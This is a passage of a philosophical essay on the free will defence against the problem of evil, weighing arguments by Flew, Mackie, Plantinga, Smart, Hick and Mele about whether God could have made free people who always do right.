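The argument fails if people in the second world do not know in advance what they will do. Suppose Clara knows her choices are determined and is deciding whether to keep the clerk's overpayment. She knows that one of her two options is impossible, given the past and the laws of nature, but not which one. So she can consider keeping the money, decide against it and intend not to keep it, which is what refraining requires on Howsepian's account. Cowan objects that most orthodox Christians believe Jesus was incapable of doing evil, and Howsepian's argument would imply that Jesus could not really refrain from evil either, or become optimally good.

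Cowan goes further and argues that God could have given people libertarian freedom and still ensured that they never did wrong. He adapts Peter Geach's suggestion that God could have made us able to choose only among good options. Geach may have meant that thoughts of evil actions would never occur to us. Cowan thinks this is not quite right, because someone who knows what is right must also know what is wrong. In his version, people understand what it means to do evil, but God has made them so that they always find it repugnant and never want to do it. They still make undetermined choices between good options. Cowan calls this Good Oriented Libertarian Freedom, or GOLF.

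If Clara had this kind of freedom, she would always return money that was not hers. But on a free Saturday she might choose between visiting a sick neighbour and teaching a child to read, and nothing would determine her choice. That choice would be unfettered in Plantinga's sense, and neither option would be wrong. The restated defence is therefore incomplete, because there can be a world where people perform only good unfettered actions, and God can ensure that it remains so.

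Plantinga's later account of freedom rules this case out. He requires "significant" freedom, which a person has when they are free to do or not do something and one of the two would be wrong. To make people capable of moral good, he says, God must make them capable of moral evil. Cowan replies that people can do moral good as long as one of their options is better than another, even if both are good. He borrows this idea of "morally relevant" freedom from Timothy Pawl and Kevin Timpe, and says he knows of no argument from Plantinga that doing good requires significant freedom.

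Cowan shows that undetermined choice alone does not make moral evil unavoidable. The people he describes would not steal from one another, but their honesty would never be up to them in the libertarian sense. Clara is free in that sense to choose how she spends her Saturday. If she returns the overpayment because God made theft repugnant to her, a libertarian can say that she deserves credit for how she spends her free time but none for returning the money. Whether this is a serious loss depends on whether honesty is less admirable when it could not have failed, a question that Flew and Plantinga left open.

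### A compatibilist's free will defence

Bishop argues that libertarians cannot easily escape this question. Suppose that Charles, the commissioner who might steal from the county, has libertarian freedom. Bishop divides the causes of his action into two stages. In the first, earlier events produce his initial mental states, such as beliefs and desires. In the second, his reasoning leads from these to action. According to Bishop, a sensible libertarian should require only that the second stage be undetermined. Nobody creates the mental states they start out with, so if freedom required these to be undetermined by outside causes, nobody could ever be free.

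God could therefore give Charles initial mental states that make it very likely, but not certain, that he will leave the money alone. Charles could still give in to temptation, and no certain knowledge of hell would coerce him. Bishop adds the Intervention Back-up Strategy: if God sees that Charles is about to steal despite the odds, he directly causes Charles to leave the money alone. If Charles faced a hundred such choices in his life and had a 99.9% chance of choosing rightly each time, there would be about a 90% chance that God never needed to step in.

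Bishop says that Charles always acts freely in those lives, because God was ready to step in but never did. He admits that when God does step in, Charles's action is not free, and calls it "free*" instead. A free* action is like a free one except that God supplies the last step, which Charles's own reasons had made very likely. Bishop suggests that a free* action is as good as a free one. He thinks libertarians can resist this only if they give up the view that a free action is simply one that a person's reasons make probable in the right way. Plantinga had also introduced a new word, to claim that unfettered action was worth more than freedom in Flew's sense, but Bishop uses his to ask what anyone would lose by accepting something slightly less than libertarian freedom.

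The strategy also requires God to know what Charles would do if left alone, which is a counterfactual of freedom. Some philosophers doubt that God could know this. If God could not, Bishop says, God could instead cause the right action every time. This version is much less appealing, because none of Charles's right actions would be free, and his reasons would never cause what he does.

Bishop concludes that libertarians and compatibilists are in much the same position, since both must explain why God did not use an available way of preventing moral evil. He thinks a compatibilist can offer a free will defence if it is "upgraded" with a reason for God to reject such methods. He suggests that even if a powerful being could fix someone's starting point without taking away her freedom, doing so might prevent her freedom from contributing to certain other important goods.

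A proposal of marriage may be one of these goods. Suppose Mairi learned that a matchmaker had secretly adjusted Murdo's glands to make him fall in love with her. Murdo would still love her and would have proposed for his own reasons. But she might have wanted a proposal that nobody had arranged, and not even an omnipotent being could arrange an unarranged proposal. Similarly, God might value relationships with people whose responses he had not ensured. He would then have to accept the risk that they would do wrong, even if compatibilism is true.

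Bishop suspects that this upgraded defence may be an atheist's Trojan horse. Its defenders concede that God could have had free people who never murder or steal, and hold that something other than their freedom made it better not to ensure this. If that is the value of an unarranged relationship, the theist must explain why it is worth more to a murder victim than her life, or why her interests do not decide the matter. Flew did not need to prove that undetermined choices are worthless. If compatibilism is true, his argument removes the usual reason for allowing moral evil, and theists need a new one.

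### Flew's later view

Flew himself moved away from the view of freedom his argument depended on. In *Human Agency and Natural Necessity* (1991), he distinguished "movings", bodily movements we can start or stop at will, from "motions" such as a heartbeat, which we cannot. He argued that we could not understand choice or physical necessity without experience of both. On his view, anyone who understands "universal, necessitating determinism" must therefore have made real choices, and is in a position to know that determinism is false.

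Flew thought that people can have a choice even when the alternatives are intolerable. He said that someone can refuse the Mafia's proverbial irresistible offer at the cost of his life. When Luther said "I can no other", he meant that he found all the alternatives intolerable, not that he was paralysed. But Flew now also held that an action cannot be physically necessitated. The next year, in *Narrowing the Divide*, he wrote that saying someone could have done otherwise is "surely" incompatible with saying that their behaviour was physically necessitated. In 1955 he had explained "could have done otherwise" in a way that avoided this conflict.

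Squires, in *Another Determined Effort*, called this later view incompatibilism and answered it much as the younger Flew might have done. Experience teaches us that we cannot prevent the sunrise but can prevent the glass in our hand from reaching our lips. Yet someone who knew enough about us might be able to conclude with certainty that we would raise the glass. We could still have avoided raising it, even though the evidence made that conclusion unavoidable. Philosophy Now's *Determinism and Human Experience* adds that Flew must show that a person who has made a choice might have chosen otherwise, and that his appeal to the experience of choosing does not establish this. Both replies are strong, because we can remember having several options in mind but can never return to the same moment to find out whether we might choose differently.

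Habermas, in *Antony Flew's Deism Revisited*, reports that Flew's book *There Is a God* (2007) describes how he abandoned compatibilism. Flew says there that more than twenty years earlier he had given up the belief that physical causes entirely determine all human choices. By the time the book appeared, he had come to believe in a God who does not intervene in human affairs. Philosophy Now's *Antony Flew 1923 2010* mentions a continuing dispute about how much of the book Flew wrote. But his articles of 1991 and 1992 had already rejected the idea that actions are physically necessitated, so the evidence for his change of mind does not depend on the book.

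Gundogdu nevertheless treats Flew as a compatibilist throughout and cites writings from the 1980s in which Flew rejects incompatibilism. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Gundogdu also says that, for Flew, desires and motives do not compel people as physical necessities do. Flew could therefore still have said that free actions have causes, while denying that those causes make the actions inevitable. But his 1955 argument needs causes that guarantee their effects. If Murdo's love explains his proposal without making it inevitable, God cannot ensure the proposal by giving him that love.

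This does not refute the earlier argument, since Flew may have been right about freedom the first time. He also did not adopt the free will defence after changing his mind. According to Habermas, he preferred to explain evil by appealing to a God like Aristotle's, who does not interfere in the world, partly because he thought the free will defence relied on special revelation. That is a strange objection to Plantinga's version, which appeals only to what is logically possible.

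## People who are never tempted

If a choice can be both free and fully caused, it seems to follow that God could have caused everyone to be good. In *Omnipotence, Evil and Supermen* (1961), Ninian Smart, a philosopher at the University of Birmingham, called compatibilism the "Compatibility Thesis" and the claim that God could have created people wholly good the "Utopia Thesis". He had doubts about the first, but he set them aside and argued that the second does not follow from it. He granted that Flew and Mackie's argument would weigh heavily against theism if it were sound, but he found it intuitively unconvincing and wanted to find out why.

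Libertarians object that if God guarantees that Charles never steals, Charles is not free. Smart asks instead whether Charles would be a good man, even if God arranged the causes so that he never stole and he acted freely all his life. On Smart's view, we call people good because of how they cope with temptation, fear, scarcity and conflicting desires. If God had to remove these to make sure that nobody went wrong, the word "good" would lose its usual meaning.

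This objection to Mackie needs two premises. The first, about what goodness means, is that human goodness involves coping with things like temptation. The second is that God could make people faultless only by removing those things. If both are true, not even an omnipotent God could make people wholly good, because the idea of God making such people would be incoherent.

### What is left of courage

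Suppose Ruth runs into a burning house to save a neighbour's child, even though she is afraid of the fire and badly wants to stay on the pavement. Most people would call this brave.

Now suppose that God had made Ruth unable to feel fear. She would still go in and risk her life for the child. We might admire her concern, but we would hesitate to call her brave, since she had no fear to master. If God had also made her fireproof, going into the house would be no harder than going into her own kitchen. She would still be doing the right thing for the right reason, but it would not take courage.

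Generosity changes in a similar way if scarcity disappears. A man who gives away half his bread when he is hungry is generous. If he could have as much bread as he liked by wishing for it, he would give up nothing by sharing it, and if everyone else could do the same, nobody would need his gift.

Honesty seems to depend much less on temptation. Clara returns the clerk's overpayment because she understands that the money belongs to someone else, and she has no desire to keep it. Her lack of temptation would be a strange reason to deny that she is honest, since many people would say that a thoroughly honest person is like this.

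The difference may be that courage, patience and self-control are by definition ways of dealing with an inner obstacle, whereas honesty and kindness consist mainly in caring about the right things. West (2023) writes about "virtues of willpower", a class that Roberts also calls the "strengths". Smart's premise about meaning is convincing for the strengths, since a world without fear would have no courage and God could not change that. But Smart needs the premise to hold for goodness as a whole, which includes more than the strengths.

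### Goodness without a struggle

Smart illustrates his view with imagined worlds he calls Utopias. In the main one, God makes people good by altering their inclinations. Charles would do no wrong in such a world, because he would never want anything it would be wrong to take. Smart thinks we have no clear reason to call such people good, and no reason to call them bad.

His view comes close to what *Temptation and Easy Virtue* calls the "Overcoming" conception, which finds virtue in resisting temptation. The rival "Unity" conception finds it in people whose desires already agree with their duty. People often credit Kant with the Overcoming conception and Aristotle with the Unity conception, but *Temptation and Easy Virtue* rejects both attributions as too simple. It also points out that believers praise God for his actions, although an omnipotent being would presumably have no difficulty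 overcoming temptation. If goodness required a struggle, they would have to stop calling God good. Many of them also believe that the saints in heaven are good and beyond temptation.

Smart could reply that he is discussing human goodness, and that "good" means something different when applied to God. But then Mackie could ask why God did not make creatures who are good in something like the way God is. They might not be human as we understand the word, and "brave" would not describe them, but they would still intentionally treat one another well.

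Plantinga offered to concede the word "free" to Flew, and Mackie could likewise concede the word "good" to Smart. If Mackie called Smart's untempted people "kind" instead, his question would be why a God who could have made a world of kind people preferred one that contains both courage and murder. To answer it, Smart would have to show that what the kind people lack is worth the murders. Pointing out that they would not be good in our sense is not enough. Even if the Utopia Thesis is false as Smart words it, the challenge to theism would be nearly as strong.

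People who improve are also a difficulty for the view that goodness requires present temptation. A man who gives up drinking may want a drink every evening for the first year, yet thirty years later never think about it. If that view were right, he would have been a better man in the first year than he is now, and each success that weakened his craving would have made him slightly worse. Smart could say that the man still deserves credit for the earlier struggle. That is plausible, and it resembles Plantinga's view that settled honesty is free if a person built it up by free choices. But Smart would then be conceding that someone can be good after temptation has gone.

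### Mackie on words and their opposites

Mackie answered Smart in *Theism and Utopia*, his 1962 reply to critics, and referred readers to several pages of his first paper, including some on the claim that good cannot exist without evil. There he had considered whether a quality must have an opposite. He suggested that everything could be red, and that we would then not notice redness or have a word for it, but everything would still be red. Similarly, he wrote, God might have made everything good, "though we should not have noticed it if he ...".

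This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the *word* "good" has meaning only if there are bad people. The inhabitants of a faultless world might have no such word, since they would never need to tell good people from bad. We can still call them good, just as we can call an animal nocturnal although it has no concept of night.

Smart's argument, however, is more about what courage consists of than about opposites. Being red doesn't require a contrast, since a red thing would still be red if everything else were. Fearless Ruth is not brave, whatever other people are like, because fear is part of courage and she has none. In Mackie's own scheme, courage is a second-order good, because it is related to fear and danger as sympathy is to pain.

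Mackie's reply to the argument from sympathy therefore also applies here. The value of courage may explain why there is fear, but it cannot explain why there is cowardice, because Ruth can be afraid and still go into the house. Mackie also remarked in 1955 that if good does need evil as a counterpart, this would excuse only just enough evil to serve that purpose. Ruth's courage requires that she fear the fire, but not that anyone lit it on purpose.

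An example from the debate about whether suffering builds character makes the same point. *A Response to Clement Dore's Soul-Making Theodicy* supposes that a case of suffering has a value of –10 and the courage it evokes has a value of +15, for a net gain of 5. Suppose two patients suffer equally, but one bears it bravely while the other takes it out on his nurses. The brave patient's courage may make up for his suffering, but nothing makes up for the other man's cruelty. Even if we accept these values, the best outcome is for both patients to be brave.

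### Tempted, but always resisting

In his 1955 paper Mackie asked only for beings who would "act freely, but always go right", not for beings who would never want to go wrong. So the obvious answer to Smart is that God should have made people who feel temptation and always resist it. Flew gave this answer in *Are Ninian Smart's Temptations Irresistible?* (1962). According to Smart's summary in *Probably* (1962), Flew held that God could have left people's inclinations alone and given them only more strength of character and a stronger sense of duty.

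Flew cited an 1832 lecture on political economy in which Richard Whately distinguished two senses of "tendency". The word can mean a cause that would produce a result if nothing interfered, or it can mean that we should expect the result. A population may outgrow its food supply if nothing checks it, but it does not follow that we should expect a famine. Temptation is a tendency in the first sense. Charles's wish for a new car would lead him to steal if nothing opposed it, which is compatible with his never stealing.

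As a crude model, suppose that the temptations Charles meets vary in strength from 1 to 10, and that he gives way only when a temptation is stronger than his honesty. If his honesty has a strength of 8, he steals whenever a temptation reaches 9 or 10. God could prevent the thefts by reducing every temptation to zero, as in Smart's Utopia, or by leaving the temptations as they are and raising Charles's honesty to 11. In the second case Charles would still want the money, sometimes very much, but he would never take it.

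A libertarian will say that Charles is not free if the strength of his honesty determines what he does. Smart cannot say this here, because he has accepted the Compatibility Thesis for the sake of argument and claims that the Utopia Thesis does not follow from it.

Charles's struggle against temptation could be real even if its result were guaranteed. He would not know that he was always going to win. If his honesty were only slightly stronger than the worst temptations, resisting them would take all the effort he had, and he would be right to think that he would have stolen if he had tried less hard.

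### Is strength of character one thing?

Smart did not accept Flew's answer, and the title of his reply, *Probably*, seems to answer the question in Flew's title. He accused Flew of treating strength of character and the sense of duty as "monolithic", as though they had nothing to do with particular dispositions such as courage. In our model, a single number measured Charles's honesty, and God could raise it. But real people do not seem to have one reserve of strength that they use against every temptation. A soldier who is steady under fire may be unable to resist whisky.

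*The Search for the Self* (1976) makes a related criticism of the idea that a rational self, separate from our ordinary character, sees our duty and supplies the will to do it. It objects that a person's strength of will depends on the character that experience has formed, and that our victories over temptation express this character as much as our defeats do. If so, God could not strengthen Ruth's resistance to fear and leave the rest of her unchanged. He would have to make her braver, and fear may have less influence on a braver woman. Smart could then say that Flew's proposal changes people's inclinations after all.

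West compares the virtues of willpower to flying buttresses, which can hold up a den of thieves as well as a cathedral. Strength of character may make a bad man more effective, since a thief who can master his nerves will steal more than one who cannot. This is presumably why Flew wanted people to have a stronger sense of duty too. God would have to improve what people care about as well as their power to act on it.

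These objections show that God's task would be more complicated than Flew's phrase suggests, but not that it involves a contradiction. If strength of character consists of many dispositions, God could strengthen each of them as much as needed. Some people already resist one kind of temptation all their lives. Some poor cashiers, for example, handle other people's money for forty years, sometimes long for it, and never take any. We still think that these cashiers are human and that their honesty is a virtue. Smart would need to show that a person who can always resist the temptation of money could not possibly also resist the temptations of anger, fear and sex. He might argue that the strengths interfere with one another, so that a man firm enough to resist every temptation would be too hard to be kind. Some firm people are like this, but others are kind.

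Faultless conduct would therefore require a better human nature, but not a different kind. People could keep their fears and desires, but dispositions that many of them already have would have to be stronger or more widespread. Such a Utopia would keep what Smart thought goodness depended on, so his premise about method is false. If the Compatibility Thesis is true, nothing in his paper shows that God could not create such a Utopia. Smart had rejected the inference from compatibilism to the possibility of faultless free people, but Flew was entitled to draw it again in 1973, provided he meant people who resist temptation.

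### Temptation without wrongdoing

A theist might say that people become stronger by failing. A child who steals sweets and feels ashamed may grow into a more honest adult than one who never stole. Snider (2020), in *The Nature of Temptation*, says that philosophers and theologians have written a great deal about how people become virtuous but have paid little attention to temptation. So it is hard to say how often failing makes people stronger. But shame at stealing is only one way of becoming honest, and an omnipotent God would not depend on it. If it matters that people earn their honesty, they could earn it by resisting temptation.

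People may not need the option of doing wrong in order to act freely. Weisberger (1995), in *Depravity, Divine Responsibility and Moral Evil*, imagines a world in which people can choose only among neutral acts, good acts and supererogatory acts, which go beyond duty. She compares them to someone who can freely choose chocolate ice cream without having all 31 flavours to choose from. People in her world would deserve praise for good or supererogatory acts and no blame for neutral ones.

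Her example resembles Cowan's people, who choose only among good options, but it is more useful against Smart because the person can take the easier option without doing wrong. Clara comes home exhausted on Friday and longs to go to bed. Her neighbour is ill and would like company. It would not be wrong for Clara to sleep, since she has worked hard all week and someone else is looking after him. If she sits up with him, she gives up something she badly wants, and we would readily call her generous. A similar example could use fear instead of tiredness, since Ruth need not have a duty to enter a burning house.

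Smart is right that some of our highest praise would make no sense in a world without fear, scarcity or conflicting desires. But all three can exist where nobody is ever tempted to do wrong.

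## The person acting on a hypnotist's suggestion

Smart accepted Flew's account of freedom and looked for a contradiction in the idea of goodness. The British philosopher of religion John Hick found Smart's argument persuasive but agreed with Flew and Mackie that God might still have made people who always overcome temptation. In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), he too provisionally accepted Flew's definition of a free act as one that comes from the agent's own nature and that nobody forces on him. He then asked what would follow if God, who gave people their nature, also wanted them to love him.

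### The library book

Suppose a hypnotist tells a patient in a trance to go to a certain library at a certain time, borrow a certain book, and forget that anyone told him to. The patient wakes up remembering nothing. When the time comes, he feels a strong desire for the book, and if he is educated he will easily think of reasons for it. He goes to the library and borrows it. His friends would say that he went of his own free will. Nobody forced him and he did what he wanted, so his act is free on Flew's definition. Hick argues that he is still not free in relation to the hypnotist, who is using him as a kind of puppet.

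A suggestion about a library book matters little, but suppose the hypnotist had told the patient to trust or love him. The patient might experience this affection like any other, but the hypnotist knows that he caused it, and he cannot value it as he values the affection of a friend who came to like him for what he is. Hick says that trust, respect and love are by nature unforced responses to another person's qualities, so producing them by manipulation is logically impossible. He cites John Wisdom, who argued in 1935 that God could not win someone's unforced love and also force it.

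If God had given people a nature that made them always do right, Hick continues, he would stand to them as the hypnotist stands to his patient. Their responses to one another and to him would seem spontaneous to them, and only God would know that he had selected the responses in advance. Hick draws a conclusion in two parts:

- God could, without contradiction, have made people whose nature guaranteed that they would always freely act rightly towards one another.
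- God could not, without contradiction, have made people whose nature guaranteed that they would freely respond to him with authentic faith, love and worship.

He thinks a universe of people with built-in devotion might have great value, but much less than one whose people came to love God without God having fixed their response.

In *The Problem of Evil*, Hick (1963) called it self-contradictory to suppose that anyone could be "infallibly guaranteed always to act rightly". He wrote that if God had predestined everything we think and do, we would be God's "helpless puppets" and not responsible in his sight, however free we seemed to ourselves. By 1966 he had withdrawn the claim about right action but kept the claim about our relation to God.

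### What Hick gives away

The American theologian David Ray Griffin objected that if Hick accepts that God could make free people who always choose the good, he must also accept that God could make free people who always respond to God with love. McDonald (1995) sets out this objection in *Towards a Contemporary Theodicy* and agrees with it. Hick accepts that an omnipotent being can bring about any logically possible being, and that a free being who always chooses the good is logically possible. But a free being who always responds to God with love is logically possible too. Hick could hardly deny this, since he would describe Jesus in this way.

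Hick can answer this by denying that God can bring about every possible being, as Plantinga did when he pointed out that God cannot create people whom he did not create. A man can have a surprise party, but he cannot throw one for himself. Similarly, a woman could love God with a love that God did not produce, but God could not produce that love. Right conduct between people does not seem to depend on its origin in this way. When Clara returns the overpayment, the clerk gets his money back from someone who wishes him well, whoever made her honest. So Hick can treat love of God and right conduct between people differently without contradicting himself.

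The difference makes Hick's position much harder to defend, though. Theft, torture and murder are things that people do to each other, and Hick has said that God could have ruled them out. The only reason left for allowing them is our relation to God. In *A Critique of John H. Hick's Theodicy*, Griffin (1981) argues that God would then be allowing moral evil for his own sake and not ours. God could have programmed people to do his will while leaving them absolutely convinced that they were free. They would feel temptation, believe that they had overcome it and enjoy their virtue. "Only God would know the difference," Griffin writes, and he doubts that a good God would permit Auschwitz for the sake of knowing it.

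Griffin goes too far in saying that creatures would lose nothing. Murdo, as well as Mairi, could object to the matchmaker who adjusted his glands, and people can have an interest in whether their love is their own even if they never find out. But Bishop's upgraded defence faced the question of the murder victim's life, and Hick's hypnotist analogy does not help answer that question.

God might also have determined how people treat each other without determining how they respond to God. Clara could be certain to return other people's money while nothing settled whether she would ever pray. This seems to give God everything Hick says God wanted, without theft. Hick could object that love of God partly consists in treating other people well, as many Christians believe, so God could not determine our conduct towards our neighbours without determining part of our response to him. That is a reasonable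 Christian view, but it undermines the first part of Hick's own conclusion.

Perhaps Hick never meant the concession to last. He says that he is criticising Flew and Mackie from within, to show that they need a fuller idea of freedom, which he then supplies and calls limited creativity. A free act comes from the agent's character, but the character does not wholly settle the act, because the person partly forms and sometimes reforms it while deciding. Hick admits that he cannot prove that we have this freedom, and appeals to our experience of making moral choices. McDonald finds it odd that he did not use this idea against Flew and Mackie directly. If people have limited creativity, God could not guarantee even that they would treat one another well, and Hick would be back to his 1963 position, an ordinary libertarian defence.

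### Loving someone for their merits

The hypnotist may also be a poor model for a creator who wants love. On Hick's own account, the patient's trust is flawed because it is not a response to anything in the hypnotist. The patient would trust him just as much if he were a swindler.

Suppose God made Clara quick to recognise goodness and disposed to love it. She loves her sick neighbour for his patience, and she loves God because God is good. If God were cruel, she would not love him. Her love is guaranteed, but only because she recognises goodness and God is good. It seems to be the response to personal merits that Hick thought a manipulator could not produce. Similarly, a music teacher who trains a pupil's ear so well that she is bound to admire his playing has not tricked her into admiring it, provided that he plays well.

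Hick could say that the teacher only influences his pupil, whereas God would guarantee the result. But it is hard to see why certainty alone should turn love into something else. Mairi might be quite certain that Murdo will love their children, and her certainty does not make his love any worse. So I think Hick has found a contradiction only in love that ignores its object, which an omnipotent creator could avoid, and not in guaranteed love as such.

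### Flew on the puppet-master

The comparison with hypnosis came from Flew. Hick mentions Flew's use of it, and in 1963 he cited Flew's 1955 essay as the source for his own reply. According to McDonald, Flew pointed out that people acting on a hypnotist's suggestion may believe they have chosen freely. Flew thought the main question raised by a creator who arranges all our choices was one of justice, and he pressed it for the rest of his life.

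Flew returned to the subject in a 2003 article, *Human Freewill and Divine Predestination*. He still says that people can act of their own free will, in the everyday sense, even if God predestined what they would do. He quotes Luther, who said that a sinner does evil of his own accord, unlike a thief dragged off to punishment by the scruff of the neck. Yet Flew calls the doctrine of predestination appalling, because God then punishes people for what he predestined them to do. Saint Paul imagines someone asking how God can find fault with people who cannot resist his will, and answers that a pot has no right to complain to the potter. Aquinas, Flew says, saw no injustice in punishing people "for offences which their Creator makes them such that they freely choose to commit".

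Flew therefore thinks that an act can be free even though it would be unjust for the creator to punish it. Similarly, if a father brings up his son to steal, the shopkeeper may reasonably blame the boy, but it would be outrageous for the father to beat him for it. Philosophers distinguish whether someone deserves blame from who has the standing, or entitlement, to blame him.

On the traditional view that Flew attacks, God has even less standing than the father. Philosophy Now's *CS Lewis God and the Problem of Evil* contrasts human fathers, who lose control of their children as they grow up, with a God who always controls everything his children do. Davies (1992), in *The Problem of Evil*, quotes Flew's remark that theists think creatures are "always utterly dependent upon God as their sustaining cause". A hypnotist's involvement ends after he makes his suggestion, but if God sustains every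 choice as a cause of it, he is still acting when the patient reaches for the book. Theists who think that God sustains us without fixing our choices can reject the comparison, as they can reject Flew's dilemma about Aquinas.

This also threatens Flew's own 1955 argument. Gundogdu notes that by compulsion Flew meant compulsion by other people. Murdo's glands do not make him a puppet, because they are part of him and nobody is using them to control him. The same goes for impersonal laws of history. In 1978, arguing against the Marxist belief in such laws, Flew insisted, "Nor are we, nor could we be puppets". But a creator who chose Murdo's glands in order to get him married is another person, and he did plan the result. If such planning makes people puppets, God could not have made free people who always do right. If it makes no difference to freedom, then sinners whom God predestined are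 also free, and Flew can object only to God's punishing them. His 2003 article takes this second view, the only one that preserves his 1955 argument.

### Ernie and the goddess

The patient in the library is an easy case for a compatibilist. His desire for the book does not respond to reasons, since he would probably feel it even if he learned that the library was closed. The hypnotist also imposed it on a grown man who already had desires and habits of his own. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), the American philosopher Alfred Mele described a case with neither of these features.

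Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe. From these she works out that a zygote, or fertilised egg, with one exact constitution, placed in a woman called Mary, will develop into a man who will bring the event about. She assembles that zygote in Mary and does nothing more. The man, Ernie, grows up with ideal self-control. When the thirty years are up, he thinks the matter over rationally, judges that a particular act is best, and does it for that reason, bringing about the event as Diana planned.

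Mele's zygote argument runs as follows:

1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible for what he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between Ernie and a person who develops from an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is morally responsible.

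Mele does not claim to have proved this, but the argument keeps him from endorsing compatibilism. Ernie's case is a much better test than Hick's hypnotist, because Ernie has forgotten nothing and acts for the reasons he would give.

Mickelson objects that the conclusion does not follow. Perhaps Ernie lacks freedom because he had no part in making himself what he is, not because the laws of nature are deterministic. Nobody makes himself from nothing, so in that case everyone is subject to the same kind of luck, and free will is impossible whether or not determinism is true. Libertarians should be wary of this explanation, because it implies that the people they call free are not free either.

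### The designed murderer and the designed donor

Suppose Diana designs two men. After equally careful thought, one will poison his uncle for the inheritance and the other will give a kidney to a stranger. If we learned the whole story, most of us would want to excuse the poisoner, at least in part, and blame Diana. It is less clear that we would stop admiring the donor. Mackie's person who always freely does right would be like the donor in every choice of his life, with God as the designer, so it matters a great deal to Mackie's argument whether we are justified in judging the two men differently.

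There is a simple argument on one side for treating the two men alike. The poisoner's excuse is that someone else settled his deed before he was born, but someone else settled the donor's deed too. If the excuse removes blame, it should also remove credit, and Mackie's faultless people would deserve no praise for their conduct.

Licon, in *Moral Manipulation & the Problem of Evil* (2013), defends part of this view with a story about two desperate men. Jones considers robbing a bank and decides against it. Smith decides to rob it, but a device in his brain stops him. Licon says that we would praise Jones and not Smith, and that we would have no reason to praise Jones either if his biology had programmed him to do right. He is right about Smith, who deserves no credit because he decided to rob the bank and only the device stopped him. But the same verdict does not carry over to a programmed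 Jones. If he is like Ernie, whom Diana designed to do right through his own judgement, he weighs his debts against the harm to the bank's customers and decides that the customers matter more.

McDonald has a different reason to deny credit. He says a virtue is a habit that someone acquires by choosing well, so an inborn virtue would really be an instinct, with only an instinct's value. This counts against a God who creates adults who are already honest. Hick also thinks that virtues people form through their own right decisions are more valuable than virtues God gives them. McDonald's argument does not count against Diana, because a zygote has no virtues. The donor becomes generous by choosing to share his toys and visit his grandmother. Diana ensured that he would make these choices, but he still had to acquire his generosity like anyone else.

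Our different reactions to the two may depend more on fairness than on freedom. Diana wronged the poisoner by giving him a vicious character and using him to kill a man, and he could justly complain of it. The donor has no such complaint. We may excuse the poisoner because we pity him, and we have no reason to pity the donor.

Diana and the donor also need not divide a fixed amount of credit between them. The recipient of the kidney can thank both Diana and the donor, who lay in pain for a week because he cared whether a stranger lived. The designed donor has credit in the sense that he did a good deed out of real concern for another person, but not in the sense that he alone settled that the deed would happen. Libertarians think real merit requires the second kind of credit, while Mackie could say of the donor, as he could say of Clara and her God-given honesty, that the first kind is enough.

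If the hypnotized donor deserves credit but the hypnotized poisoner deserves no blame, the conclusion is stronger than the one Mackie argued for. God could then have made a world full of praiseworthy people, and the wrongdoers he made instead would not be to blame for what they do.

### Accepting that Ernie is free

A compatibilist can deny that Diana's design takes away Ernie's freedom. John Martin Fischer does so in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, where he imagines that Ernie's parents are an ordinary couple, John and Mary, who conceive him with a specific intention about what he will do thirty years later. Fischer finds their intention "completely irrelevant" to whether the adult Ernie is responsible for doing it. Diana has better information than John and Mary and more control over the zygote, but she too forms her intention long before Ernie can think.

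The argument is strong because Ernie's life would be no different if the same atoms had come together by chance, without anyone's intention. He would have the same childhood, weigh the same reasons and do the same thing. If he is responsible in that case, it is hard to see how someone else's motive, thirty years earlier, could take his responsibility away. If it could, we would have to know what people's makers intended before we could thank or blame anybody.

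A compatibilist who says this has to accept that Diana can plan a murder down to the hour, create a man to commit it, and leave him fully to blame. He can add that Diana is even more to blame. But many people will still feel that Ernie is her instrument, and the compatibilist has to treat that feeling as a mistake. He also needs to explain why Ernie is free and the patient in the library is not. If he says that only a person's present state of mind matters, and that the patient is not free because his desire does not respond to reasons, he faces a harder case. On this view, a kind man would be fully responsible for the first cruel thing he did after Diana replaced his whole character overnight with a rational and self-controlled cruelty.

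This answer helps Mackie's argument. If Ernie is free, God could have designed a world of people like the donor, and they would deserve as much credit as anyone can in a deterministic world.

### Designing a character and overriding one

Other compatibilists look for a difference between cases. There is an obvious one between the man whose character Diana replaces overnight and Ernie, whom she designs from the beginning. The first man's cruelty at breakfast is not his own, because Diana overrode the character he already had, and the cruelty did not come from anything he had valued or decided. Ernie had no earlier self to override. The character she planned is the only one he has ever had, so it is his if it is anyone's. The hypnotist's patient is like the man at breakfast, since the desire for the book came from outside a life that was already under way.

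Hypnosis seems sinister because it interferes with someone who already exists, and this counts against Hick's use of the example. A God who creates people from the beginning interferes with no one, so he is not like a hypnotist. He would be like one only if he changed people he had already made.

The explanation has awkward consequences. Two men might be exactly alike this morning, with the same values and power to reason, yet only one would be responsible for what he does today, because of what happened to them years ago. Compatibilists who think responsibility depends on a person's history accept this. They also have to say when a child has enough character for someone to override. A sect that starts to train a man in hatred when he is twenty overrides the character he already has. If it starts with a baby, there is hardly any character to override, so the theory seems to imply that the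 child's hatred is more his own than the older recruit's. That is hard to believe, although it might help to say that the sect also cripples the child's ability to question what he learns, which Diana did not do to Ernie.

A compatibilist can also grant that Ernie is not free and still hold that ordinary people in a deterministic universe are, if there is a relevant difference between him and them. Schlosser's *Manipulation and the Zygote Argument* rejects the premise that there is no significant difference, and argues that manipulation arguments in general face a dilemma. One way to put such a dilemma is that if Diana does something to Ernie that nature does not do to us, we can learn nothing about ourselves from his case, and if she does not, we have no reason to call him unfree. For those who grant that Ernie is unfree, the most likely difference is that Diana intended his act and had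 the power to ensure it, whereas nobody intended ours.

This would save compatibilism but undermine Flew's and Mackie's argument. In the universe they describe, God chose the laws and the starting conditions so that everyone would do right. He intended each good act and had the power to ensure it, so the people there would be in Ernie's position, not ours. Murdo could then be free in a deterministic world that nobody had planned, but not in the same world, with the same wedding, if God had planned it. A compatibilist who finds that absurd has to return to the view that Ernie is free.

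## The person who would go wrong if left free

Plantinga does not have to decide whether Ernie is free. On his view, nobody acts freely if someone else has determined what he will do, so God could not have filled a world with free people by designing them all like the kidney donor. But in another version of Mackie's argument, God could perhaps have made people who always chose well even though nothing determined their choices. Over about ten years, Plantinga developed the reply that such people are possible, but that God may not have been able to create any.

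### One sentence with two meanings

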